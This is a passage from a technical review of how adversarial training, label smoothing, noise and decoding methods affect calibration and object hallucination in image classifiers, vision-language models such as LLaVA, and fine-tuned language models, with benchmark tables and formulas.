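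Robust classifiers were usually less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a robust wide 28-layer ResNet classified 89.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.1% for its ordinary counterpart. For a 34-layer design, the figures were 84.9% and 95.3%. On ImageNet, an ordinary 50-layer ResNet classified 76.1% of clean images correctly, while three robust versions classified between 53.8% and 63.9% correctly. Under PGD attack, the robust versions still classified 29% to 42% of the images correctly, and the ordinary one got every image wrong.

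The pairs differed in more than adversarial training. Many laboratories had trained the robust networks, each with its own settings and some with extra data. Grabinski and colleagues trained the ordinary CIFAR networks themselves, with the same settings throughout and no extra data. Some of these were surprisingly inaccurate; one of the largest designs reached only 87.9% on CIFAR-10, less than several of its robust counterparts. The study therefore shows how robust networks behave, but we can't attribute every difference to adversarial training. All the networks were also convolutional, so the results may not hold for vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches.

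### Less confident, but not always better calibrated

Grabinski and colleagues use "overconfidence" to mean a network's average confidence in its wrong answers. A network can lower this number and still become worse calibrated. If it is right on a share $a$ of images, with average confidence $c_r$ in its right answers and $c_w$ in its wrong ones, then

$$\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy} = (1-a)\,c_w - a\,(1-c_r).$$

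Suppose an ordinary network is right 95% of the time, with a confidence of 99% when right and 85% when wrong. Its average confidence is 3.3 points above its accuracy. A robust version is right 85% of the time, with a confidence of 80% when right and 50% when wrong. Its confidence when wrong is much lower, but its average confidence is 9.5 points below its accuracy. Its ECE must therefore be at least 9.5%, while the ordinary network's could be as low as 3.3%.

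The paper does report a much lower ECE for the robust CIFAR-10 networks, 0.19 on clean photographs compared with 0.67 for the ordinary ones. But 0.67 can't be the usual ECE of an accurate, overconfident network. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the network's error rate, and most of the ordinary networks had error rates between 4% and 13%. The paper's general formula for ECE includes versions that give extra weight to the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy, which may explain the high figures. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports an ECE of only 0.025 for an ordinary wide 28-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10.

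On CIFAR-100, the reported average ECE on clean photographs is almost the same for ordinary networks (0.31) and robust ones (0.30). Under PGD, the robust networks' ECE was slightly higher, although a caption in the paper describes it as significantly lower on all samples. These figures also look too high for ordinary networks that were right on 61% to 80% of the photographs. The paper concludes more carefully that robust networks are consistently less overconfident, in its sense of the word, but not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

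### Why training on worst cases lowers confidence

In a simple example, each image has a single feature $x$, which is either 1 or −1, and the gap between the scores of two labels is $wx$. The label matches the sign of $x$ in 90% of the images. Ordinary training gives $w = 2.20$, at which the classifier's confidence is 90%, the same as its accuracy.

Now let an attack shift $x$ by up to 0.5. If the label matches the sign of $x$, the worst change moves $x$ halfway to zero, and if it doesn't match, the worst change moves $x$ further from zero. The average loss is then

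$$0.9\log\bigl(1+e^{-0.5w}\bigr) + 0.1\log\bigl(1+e^{1.5w}\bigr),$$

which is smallest when $w$ is about 1.63. The network still gets 90% of clean images right, but its confidence in them is only 84%. A larger weight would increase the damage from the attack, so adversarial training favours a smaller one. The effect resembles that of weight decay, but here its size depends on how far an attack can move the image.

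Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) make the same point more generally in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*. They argue that ordinary training moves a network's probabilities towards the true ones, while adversarial training leaves the network less confident than the true probabilities warrant. If so, an adversarially trained network would be underconfident on clean images even if ordinary training would have left it calibrated.

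This loss of confidence helps when an attacker targets the confidence itself. An attacker might alter medical data so that a network gives low confidence for every patient, which would overload a hospital with unnecessary tests, or raise the network's confidence so that software accepts an answer a person should have checked. Ledda and colleagues find that adversarial training narrows the range of uncertainty an attacker can produce, even without a defence designed for that purpose.

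Adversarial training can also lower confidence by giving the network conflicting labels. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) analyses a case like this one. Suppose all cat pictures are identical, all dog pictures are identical, and an attack can turn either into the other. Cats make up 70% of the pictures. Ordinary training learns to tell them apart perfectly. Adversarial training also presents the dog picture with the label "cat" and the cat picture with the label "dog", and the loss is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 70% for both. The network is then calibrated, since it is 70% confident and right 70% of the time, but it gets every dog wrong. Photographs of different classes are seldom this similar, so the effect probably matters most when training allows large alterations.

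### Easily attacked images are also poorly calibrated

Qin and colleagues instead used attacks to find the images on which ordinary networks were overconfident. For each test image, they searched for the smallest change that would flip the network's answer, then sorted the images into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest to attack.

Accuracy and confidence both rose from the most easily attacked group of images to the hardest to attack, and confidence was higher than accuracy in every group on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In general, ECE was highest for the easily attacked images and close to zero for the hardest to attack, but the most easily attacked group on ImageNet was relatively well calibrated. Five separately trained networks also disagreed more about the easily attacked images.

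The link between attacks and calibration is partly expected, because an image is easy to attack if it lies close to the border between two classes, where the network makes most of its mistakes. Images far from any border are almost always classified correctly, which leaves little room for overconfidence. So the result doesn't show that vulnerability to attack causes miscalibration, but it does provide a way to find the images whose labels should be less certain during training.

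The method that Qin and colleagues built on this is a form of label smoothing that sets a lower target for the correct label on images that are easier to attack. Training starts with a target of 100% for every group. After each pass through the data, the program compares confidence with accuracy in the matching group of held-out images and updates the target for group $r$:

$$\text{target}_r \leftarrow \text{target}_r - \alpha\,(\text{confidence}_r - \text{accuracy}_r).$$

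For example, if a group has a confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 80%, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the target drops from 100% to 99%. The other labels share the remaining 1% equally. The network trains only on clean images, so this isn't adversarial training. The simpler version uses attacks only to sort the images, which can be done once before training.

On clean photographs, a version that updated the sorting during training reduced ECE from 2.5% to 0.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 6.1% to 2.3% on CIFAR-100, with little change in accuracy. The next table gives average ECE for networks trained on clean photographs and tested on corrupted ones.

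| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.7% | 10.7% |
| Label smoothing, fixed target | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| Label smoothing, one updated target | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| Label smoothing, ten groups | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Ensemble of five ordinary networks | 6.5% | 4.2% |

Sorting the images helped, since the version with a single updated target did worse on both datasets. The improvement was larger on CIFAR-10, where one network did as well as an ensemble of five. Sorting by some other measure of difficulty might have worked too.

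Temperature scaling was again competitive. On corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs, it lowered ECE from 18.2% to 14.0%. The new method lowered it to 14.2% when the program sorted the images once, and to 13.2% when the program repeated the attacks throughout training, which takes far more computation.

*What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (2023) applies a similar idea to altered copies of training images. It softens each copy's label according to how far the copy is from the clean data, and reports better accuracy, calibration and resistance to attack.

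### Training a network to doubt attacked images

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to assign 100% confidence to the correct label, even for a heavily altered image. Stutz and colleagues think this is why robust networks often fail when an attack differs from the ones in training. Training a network to be fully confident on images altered up to the allowed limit doesn't teach it to be less confident on images altered slightly more.

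Their alternative lowers the target as the alteration grows. For an alteration $\delta$ with limit $\varepsilon$, the correct label keeps a share

$$\lambda = \left(1 - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)^{10}$$

of the probability, and all the labels, including the correct one, divide the rest equally. Here $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. With ten labels, an alteration a tenth of the way to the limit has a target of 41% for the correct label. Halfway to the limit, the target is already about 10%, the same as for every other label. Half of the training images remain clean and keep their ordinary labels.

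Like Cheon and Paik's warm-up with random noise, this method trains a network to spread its probability evenly when it has little basis for an answer. But it is used throughout training, with images that would otherwise mislead the network. Software can then reject any image that the network classifies with low confidence. Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that each network would reject at most 1% of the clean images it had classified correctly.

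The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10. The first column counts every clean image, and the others count only images that passed the threshold.

| Training | Clean, all | Clean | Attack as in training | Different attack | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.3% | 7.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 12.3% |
| Adversarial | 16.6% | 15.5% | 62.7% | 98.4% | 16.2% |
| New method | 10.1% | 6.7% | 68.4% | 52.2% | 8.5% |

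The "different attack" limits the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. Adversarial training gave almost no protection against it, while the new method roughly halved the error rate. The new method also avoided most of the loss of accuracy on clean images, but it was slightly weaker against the attack used in training. The team also altered random noise to raise the networks' confidence. Networks trained with the new method rejected all of the resulting images, while the adversarially trained networks in the table accepted 75% of them.

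The low error rate on corrupted photographs may be misleading, because a network can achieve one by rejecting most of the difficult images. The error rates alone don't show how many corrupted photographs each network classified.

The example with cats and dogs shows why accuracy recovers. An altered cat that looks like the dog picture now has a target of 50% for each label instead of 100% for "cat". If clean and altered pictures are equally common in training, the average target for "dog" on the dog picture is

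$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65.$$

The network therefore classifies the dog picture correctly but with only 65% confidence, although it is never wrong. Despite the method's name, we shouldn't expect it to calibrate confidence on clean images. In tests by Qin and colleagues, it barely changed ECE on CIFAR-10, from 2.5% to 2.4%, and raised it on CIFAR-100 from 6.1% to 8.0%. The method does improve the separation between normal and suspicious images, which is more useful for abstention than a small ECE.

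### Blur and camera noise

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) showed that whether adversarial training helps with blur and camera noise depends heavily on the size of the alterations used in training. We might not expect it to help, since blur and noise change an image far more than the training attacks do, and earlier studies disagreed about whether it did.

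Researchers trained 18-layer ResNets and tested them on 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, an ordinary network was right about 75% of the time. Adversarial training that changed each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, the usual limit, gave an accuracy of 73.8%. With a limit of 1, accuracy was 82.7%. Training against strong attacks lowers accuracy on clean photographs, and this loss carries over to corrupted ones. The network that best resists attacks is therefore a poor choice for corrupted photographs.

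The next table compares two ways of limiting the alterations, with a limit chosen separately for each. ImageNet-100 contains 100 of the ImageNet categories.

| Images and training | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-10, limit per pixel | 93.3% | 82.7% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10, limit on total change | 93.6% | 83.4% | 10.5% |
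| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 86.6% | 47.5% | 10.0% |
| ImageNet-100, limit per pixel | 86.5% | 47.7% | 12.4% |
| ImageNet-100, limit on total change | 86.3% | 48.4% | 9.4% |

On CIFAR-10, mild adversarial training made networks more accurate and better calibrated on corrupted photographs, and reduced accuracy on clean ones by less than two points. The advantage remained after rescaling with a temperature, which reduced ECE to 6.7% for adversarial training with the per-pixel limit and 11.3% for ordinary training. So adversarial training did more than lower every confidence by the same factor. But on the larger photographs of ImageNet-100, the gains were tiny, and the per-pixel limit made calibration worse.

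Kireev and colleagues also found that ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs tended to keep falling as the limit grew, even where accuracy also fell. This may only mean that harsher training made the networks less informative, because a network that gives every label the same probability is also calibrated.

A simpler option is to add random noise to the training images. If the program adds noise to every image, the network can adapt to that particular amount. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 on each (on a scale from 0 to 1) nearly always moves the photograph a total distance of about

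$$0.05 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 2.8.$$

The network hardly ever trains on images closer to the originals. Kireev and colleagues found that the network's loss was lowest near the amount of noise used in training and rose for both stronger and weaker noise. Adversarial training avoids this problem because it searches for the worst change anywhere within the limit.

Adding noise to only half of the images also solved the problem, and raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs from 80.5% to 85.0%, higher than either version of adversarial training achieved. Adding random noise also requires no search for the worst case. But the comparison somewhat favours random noise, because one of the 15 test corruptions was the same kind of noise.

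### Why fog and low contrast are different

Even with a well-chosen limit, adversarial training made networks less accurate on foggy and low-contrast photographs. The drop in accuracy can be large when training uses strong attacks. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier experiment in which accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs with severely reduced contrast fell from 85.7% to 55.3%.

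Their explanation uses the fact that any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves describe gradual changes across the image, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high-frequency waves describe fine detail. Natural photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Random noise affects all frequencies equally, so compared with a photograph it contains a lot of high-frequency change. Blur removes fine detail. Fog mostly changes low frequencies, and so does a loss of contrast. Reducing the contrast of an image $X$ with average brightness $m$ to a fraction $c$ gives

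$$X' = m + c\,(X - m), \qquad X' - X = -(1-c)\,(X - m).$$

The change is a faint negative of the photograph itself, so it contains the same mixture of frequencies, most of them low.

Yin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail, which noise and blur easily disturb, and rely on broad patterns, which fog and low contrast disturb. To test this, they added wave patterns of a single frequency to CIFAR-10 photographs. An ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained network made far fewer errors at high frequencies but more at the lowest. When they added noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the adversarially trained network's error rate was more than twice that of the ordinary one.

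In another test, they removed the fine detail from images before a network received them, which forces the network to use low frequencies without adversarial training. This improved accuracy on noisy and blurred photographs and reduced it on foggy and low-contrast ones, as the explanation predicts.

But the explanation that networks handle the frequencies they were trained on doesn't always work. When Yin and colleagues trained a network with noise that had the same frequencies as fog, accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The network did become more resistant to low-frequency wave patterns, so this resistance isn't enough to recognise objects in fog. One possible reason is that real fog also reduces the contrast between an object and its background, whereas added noise doesn't.

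Later work also suggests that the pattern depends on the network. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to vary with its training data and design as well as its training method. Training on more varied alterations may avoid the trade-off. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, AutoAugment, which trains a network on many kinds of altered images, improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions.

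Grabinski and colleagues tested robust and ordinary CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted photographs. The robust networks were less confident in their wrong answers than the ordinary ones for every type of corruption. But on photographs with altered fog, brightness, contrast or colour saturation, their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than that of the ordinary networks. A confidence threshold would therefore work less well with the robust networks on these photographs.

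## Object hallucination in vision-language models

Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that are not in the picture. Adversarial training helps these models resist attacks, but it did not reduce object hallucination on unaltered pictures. The first adversarially trained models scored clearly worse than the ordinary model on a standard hallucination test, and later ones came close to matching it. Two other methods that borrow ideas from dropout and adversarial training without changing the model's weights produced small improvements. All these results are error counts and don't compare the models' confidence with their accuracy.

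### How a picture reaches the language model

An image encoder cuts the picture into patches. LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model, uses pictures of 336 × 336 pixels and patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a connecting network converts these lists into visual tokens, which have the same form as the language model's representations of words. The language model reads the visual tokens, then the user's question, and writes its answer one token at a time. Another open model, InstructBLIP, condenses the whole picture into 32 visual tokens, while LLaVA-NEXT uses thousands.

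LLaVA's encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions. The language model learned separately from text, where forks are often mentioned near plates. LLaVA could therefore hallucinate a fork because the encoder misrepresents the picture or because the language model relies on which objects usually appear together.

*From Pixels to Tokens* (2024) looked for the source of object hallucination in MiniGPT-v2, which hallucinated on 413 of 3,000 questions about objects. In 308 of these cases, the model detected the objects correctly but gave the wrong answer. Much of the necessary information was apparently available, but the language model failed to use it.

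### POPE and CHAIR

POPE is a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" Half of the questions ask about objects that are in the image. The absent objects are chosen in three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the image. The third set is the hardest. It is called "adversarial" but is unrelated to adversarial training.

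The usual score combines precision $P$, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall $R$, the share of present objects that get a "yes":

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Answering "yes" when an object is absent is a hallucination and lowers precision. Missing an object that is present lowers recall. Both reduce F1, so a drop in F1 doesn't always mean more hallucination. A model that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%, so an F1 in the low 70s is poor.

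CHAIR checks captions that a model writes freely. One version is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture, and the other is the share of captions with at least one such object. If three captions mention ten objects in total and one of these is absent, the scores are 10% and 33%. CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of object, and a model can improve its score by mentioning fewer things.

### Making CLIP resist attacks

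Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, compared two ways of fine-tuning CLIP with adversarial training. The older one, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match altered ImageNet photographs with the names of their categories. Their own method, FARE, needs no labels. It trains the new encoder $\phi$ to minimise

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\lVert\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert^2,$$

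so that its output for the worst alteration of a picture stays close to the original encoder's output for the unaltered picture. They then put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5 without retraining the rest of the model.

The robust encoders resisted attacks well. In one test, an attacker altered images to make LLaVA write a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell stocks. This succeeded in all 150 attempts with the ordinary encoder. It never succeeded with encoders trained on images whose pixel values had been changed by up to 4 on a scale from 0 to 255, when the attack was held to the same limit. Adversarial training prevented some false statements, but only ones caused by an attacker.

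LLaVA's POPE scores on unaltered pictures were lower with adversarially trained encoders. Its average F1 was 84.5% with the ordinary encoder. With FARE it was 80.8% at a training limit of 2 and 76.3% at a limit of 4, and with TeCoA it was 75.9% and 72.2%. The comparison between the two limits is the most informative, because the encoder's design, its training photographs and the language model were all the same. Stronger adversarial training gave a lower score with both methods. The reduction in hallucination that Schlarmann and colleagues attribute to FARE is only relative to TeCoA.

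They give two reasons for TeCoA's poor results. It trains on a fixed list of ImageNet categories, which can distort the representation of everything else. It also uses only the direction of the encoder's output, whereas LLaVA uses both direction and length. With TeCoA at a limit of 4, LLaVA described an unaltered picture of a busy city street as a group of people standing in a parking lot.

FARE avoids both problems but still changes the encoder's output for unaltered images, so the language model receives slightly different input from what it was trained on.

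### Adversarial training from the start

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) suspected that brief fine-tuning on ImageNet was the problem. They trained a CLIP-style encoder from scratch on altered pictures from the web, using billions of training samples, and built a LLaVA model on it. In two further versions, they also altered the pictures while training LLaVA to follow instructions, choosing changes that made it predict the wrong next word. When they tried this second step with an ordinary CLIP encoder, the model was useless.

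The table compares their models with LLaVA models that use the earlier encoders. The caption scores measure similarity to captions written by people, and higher is better. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 4.

| LLaVA with | POPE F1, unaltered | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 85.9% | 121.7 | 4.4 |
| TeCoA, limit 4 | 75.0% | 94.0 | 41.1 |
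| FARE, limit 4 | 77.8% | 106.8 | 52.8 |
| New encoder | 84.8% | 120.1 | 100.1 |
| New encoder, altered instruction pictures, limit 4 | 84.2% | 116.6 | 104.4 |
| New encoder, altered instruction pictures, limit 8 | 83.0% | 108.6 | 95.4 |

The three new models resist attacks far better than the earlier robust models, and their POPE scores drop much less. Wang and colleagues claim "fewer hallucinations" in their abstract, but this holds only in comparison with those earlier models. All three scored slightly below the ordinary model.

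This near-tie may make adversarial training look better than it is, because the new encoder is larger than CLIP and was trained on different data. An equally large encoder trained without attacks might have scored higher than either. The three new models can be compared more fairly, and their POPE scores fell as the team added adversarial training and then strengthened it.

These POPE scores are all for unaltered pictures, so they don't show whether a robust encoder prevents invented objects under attack. The caption scores suggest that it would, since the ordinary model's captions under attack were almost unrelated to the picture. But a model can resist an attacker's sentence and still describe the picture poorly. In another test, the TeCoA model never produced the attacker's sentence at the limit of 4, yet its caption score averaged only 65, compared with 121 for the model with the new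 encoder.

### Dropout Decoding

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced Dropout Decoding in *From Uncertainty to Trust*. The method removes some of the visual tokens while a trained model generates its answer, whereas ordinary dropout switches off units inside the network. NeurIPS published the study in 2025 as *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Reliability with Uncertainty-Guided Dropout Decoding*, but the results here come from the 2024 preprint.

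The program first works out which words each visual token suggests. It runs the visual tokens through the language model and reads off a probability distribution over words, $q_i$, at each one. In one picture, some patches suggested specific words such as "Berlin" and "map", while others suggested only common words such as "the". The program then compares each distribution with the average $\bar q$ over the whole picture:

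$$U_i = \sum_w q_i(w)\,\log\frac{q_i(w)}{\bar q(w)}.$$

Fang and colleagues treat $U_i$ as a measure of the model's uncertainty about a patch. Its average over all patches has the same form as the disagreement that Ma and colleagues measured between dropout passes. But $U_i$ compares patches, and a patch can differ from the others without being unclear. Suppose the model assigns "street" to three patches and "sign" to a fourth, each with certainty. The average is 75% "street" and 25% "sign", so $U_i$ is $\log\frac{4}{3} = 0.29$ for each street patch and $\log 4 = 1.39$ for the sign, even though the model is equally certain about all four.

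Before generating each word, the program makes three copies of the visual tokens and randomly drops some from each. A token with the lowest $U_i$ has a 10% chance of being dropped from any copy. For a token with the highest $U_i$, the chance is 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the copy. The model predicts the next word from each copy, and the program uses the word that at least two predictions share. If all three predictions differ, it uses the one from the copy with the fewest dropped tokens.

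This could easily remove the most informative parts of the picture, so an optional first pass protects some of them. In this pass, the model guesses the next word, and the program keeps every visual token that strongly suggests that word. For example, the sign patch stays if the guess is "sign", but any patch may be dropped if the guess is "dog" and no patch suggests a dog. The extra pass roughly doubles the computation.

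The next table gives CHAIR scores for ordinary decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely word, and for the full version of Dropout Decoding.

| Model | Captions with a hallucination | Hallucinated share of objects |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 42.2% → 39.8% | 12.8% → 11.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 27.9% → 24.5% | 7.9% → 6.6% |
| LLaVA-NEXT | 28.8% → 26.3% | 8.1% → 7.4% |

All the scores improved, but those in the first column improved by only 2.4 to 3.3 points, and their standard deviations are between 1.3 and 2.9. Fang and colleagues report that on InstructBLIP the method beat the second-best one by about 16% on objects and 12% on captions, but those figures match the comparison with ordinary decoding. The second-best method was beam search, which tracks several possible continuations at once, and the advantage over it was only about 4% on objects and 5% on captions.

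The models didn't achieve this by mentioning fewer real objects. On THRONE, a separate test of free descriptions, recall rose very slightly for all three models, for example from 0.847 to 0.851 for LLaVA-1.5, and precision rose too. So the captions seem to have become a little more accurate.

It's less clear that the uncertainty score causes the improvement. The main experiments vary the number of copies and leave out the preliminary pass, but none drops visual tokens purely at random. Voting over three partial views of the picture might help regardless of how the program chooses which patches to drop.

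### Adding helpful noise to the picture

Random noise normally makes object hallucination worse. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) found that adding Gaussian noise to a picture made models overlook what was visible and rely more on expectations learned from language. *Poison as Cure* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used this effect to design noise that reduces hallucination. Its method, visual adversarial perturbation, searches for a small change to each picture that makes the model's answer depend more on the picture.

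For a question such as "Is there an airplane in the image?", the program compares three texts:

- the model's answer to the question about the slightly altered picture;
- its description of the same picture when it gets no question;
- its description of a copy buried in noise, which shows what it writes when it can see very little.

A good alteration makes the first two texts similar to each other and different from the third. With $S$ for similarity in meaning and positive weights $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the program tries to increase

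$$L = a_1 S(\text{answer},\text{description}) - a_2 S(\text{answer},\text{noise text}) - a_3 S(\text{description},\text{noise text}).$$

It doesn't need access to the model's weights. It adds ten random patterns $\gamma_n$ to the picture $x$, one at a time, and sees how much each one changes $L$. The direction for the alteration is then

$$\frac{1}{10\,\beta}\sum_{n=1}^{10}\bigl[L(x+\beta\gamma_n)-L(x)\bigr]\gamma_n,$$

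where $\beta$ sets the strength of the patterns. Unlike in adversarial training, the search looks for a helpful alteration, and the weights stay as they are.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight open models released between September 2023 and December 2024. The table shows their results on POPE's hardest questions.

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 81.8% → 82.8% | 74.5% → 75.3% | 90.7% → 92.0% |
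| InstructBLIP | 81.2% → 82.0% | 82.2% → 82.5% | 81.3% → 82.4% |
| Intern-VL2 | 80.7% → 82.8% | 92.5% → 94.5% | 71.6% → 73.7% |
| Intern-VL2-MPO | 85.6% → 87.6% | 90.6% → 91.6% | 81.1% → 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 85.6% → 86.3% | 91.1% → 92.4% | 80.7% → 80.9% |
| Qwen-VL2 | 86.0% → 87.0% | 87.2% → 88.9% | 84.9% → 85.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 86.3% → 86.7% | 92.7% → 93.5% | 80.7% → 81.1% |
| Ovis1.6-Gemma2 | 85.3% → 86.0% | 91.2% → 91.7% | 80.2% → 81.0% |

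F1 rose by 0.4 to 2.1 points, partly because the models overlooked fewer real objects. For LLaVA-1.5, the figures imply that per 3,000 questions, hallucinated objects fell from about 467 to 454 and overlooked ones from about 139 to 119. For Qwen-VL2, most of the gain came from a drop in hallucinated objects, from about 187 to 160.

Gaussian noise of the same strength gave lower F1 scores than the optimised noise in all eight models, so the direction of the change matters. The usual strength was 2, and in Intern-VL2, optimised noise at strengths of 16 and above gave worse results than the original picture. The team chose the weights in $L$ and the amount of noise in the buried copy separately for most of the models. If they did this on similar POPE questions, it could account for part of the gains, which are small.

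The method also lowered CHAIR scores, though often only slightly. Out of 1,000 short captions by LLaVA-1.5, the number with a hallucinated object fell from 66 to 65 with one prompt and from 69 to 65 with another. Fang and colleagues found hallucinations in 42% of the same model's captions, but Zhang and colleagues limited responses to 30 characters, which leaves little room for invented objects.

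The search takes a lot of computation because the model has to respond many times to each picture. A smaller model can make the noise for a larger one. Noise made with a 1-billion-weight version of Intern-VL2 raised the F1 of the 8-billion-weight version from 80.7% to 82.5%, with an eighth of the computation.

### Better use of the picture, or less confidence?

POPE would be a convenient test of calibration, since one could read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for every question and compare them with accuracy. F1 uses only the answers, which temperature scaling does not change, so the F1 gains from optimised noise must come from something other than a uniform reduction in confidence.

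On the hardest POPE questions, precision and recall both rose in all eight models. If the models had hallucinated less only because they answered "yes" less often, precision would usually have risen and recall fallen. They became slightly better at telling present objects from absent ones, which points to better use of the picture.

The BEAF test examines this more directly by editing an object out of a picture and repeating the question. LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly both before and after the edit for only 34.3% of removed objects. For 60.7%, it correctly said "yes" before the edit and wrongly said "yes" again afterwards. With optimised noise, the first figure rose only to 34.8% and the second stayed at 60.7%. The noise helped Intern-VL2-MPO more, reducing the share of removed objects that the model still reported from 23.7% to 21.9%.

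Adversarially trained encoders don't offer a simple way to reduce confidence either. In a classifier, adversarial training acts directly on the answer probabilities, but an image encoder passes visual tokens to a language model, which produces the probabilities. A less informative encoder might even make the language model rely more on its learned priors, as it does when an image is noisy. That would fit the lower POPE scores, but F1 alone can't confirm it.

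Some evidence suggests that models are uncertain when they hallucinate objects. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that hallucinated objects mostly had low probabilities when the model generated them, while real objects more often had high ones. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) reports a related pattern in attention, the mechanism by which a model weights the tokens in its context. Attention concentrated on the matching part of the image for real objects but spread over many irrelevant parts for hallucinated ones.

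These signals may be too weak to act on. *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021) found only weak correlations between uncertainty and hallucination in four older captioning models. The correlation was stronger for uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge than for uncertainty due to ambiguity in the data. A word's probability can also be low for a harmless reason, such as the model splitting probability between "sofa" and "couch". Still, if many invented objects have low probabilities, a program could remove low-probability objects from the caption without making the model any less confident, though it would remove some real objects too.

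## Fine-tuning language models with noise, adversarial perturbations and softened targets

Fine-tuning on a small set of examples can make a language model overconfident, as it did with LLaMA-13b in the weight-decay experiments. Researchers have tried to prevent this by adding noise or adversarial changes inside the model, or by using softened targets, which give the correct answer less than 100% probability. Softened targets have greatly reduced ECE on multiple-choice questions, even on question sets the model had not been trained on.

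The evidence on false statements is weaker. Adding noise improved hallucination scores in only about half of the settings in the main test. Training on a larger model's probabilities improved one measure of hallucination but often worsened another. None of the main comparisons measured both calibration and false statements, so they can't show whether improving calibration reduces false statements.

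### Why text needs a different method

No word is only slightly different from another, so adversarial training for text usually alters the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Let $e$ be the embeddings of a training text and $g = \nabla_e L$ the gradient of the loss with respect to them. The most damaging change of length $\varepsilon$ is approximately

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},$$

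which raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$. The program then takes an ordinary training step on $e+\delta$. The altered embeddings usually match no real words, so the model trains on inputs that no user could type.

The method may not help much with typing errors. If someone types "recieve" instead of "receive", the model may split the word into different tokens, each with its own embedding. That is a large change to the model's input, so resistance to small changes in embeddings may not carry over to misspelt text, just as resistance to pixel attacks didn't carry over to fog.

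Kong and colleagues used altered embeddings to calibrate BERT in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). Some of the altered examples lay between real training texts, which made the model's probabilities change more smoothly from one text to the next. For others, which lay further from real text, the model learned to spread its probability evenly over all the labels. Stutz and colleagues' method for images also teaches low confidence on unusual inputs. Kong and colleagues reported a lower ECE and better detection of unfamiliar texts than earlier methods. Their models only classified text, so the study didn't measure false statements in free writing.

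### Random noise between layers

Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, used random noise instead of worst-case changes. They added it to the hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Their program first compares the size of each layer's signals with how much noise disturbs them. It then picks a few layers, usually the three with the highest or the lowest ratio, and adds noise to their hidden states $h$:

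$$\tilde h = h + \sigma\,\xi, \qquad \sigma \propto \sigma_{\text{base}}\cdot \text{MAD}(h)\cdot w(h)\cdot e^{\bar H}.$$

Here $\xi$ is standard normal noise, $\sigma_{\text{base}}$ is the noise strength the researchers choose, and MAD is the typical distance of the values from their median. The weight $w$ reduces the noise on values far from the median. $\bar H$ is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, so $e^{\bar H}$ is the effective vocabulary that Ramesh and colleagues measured in private models. Other things being equal, a model that always splits its probability evenly among four tokens gets four times as much noise as a model that is certain.

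The training loss has three parts:

$$L = 0.5\,L_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{soft}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{consistent}}.$$
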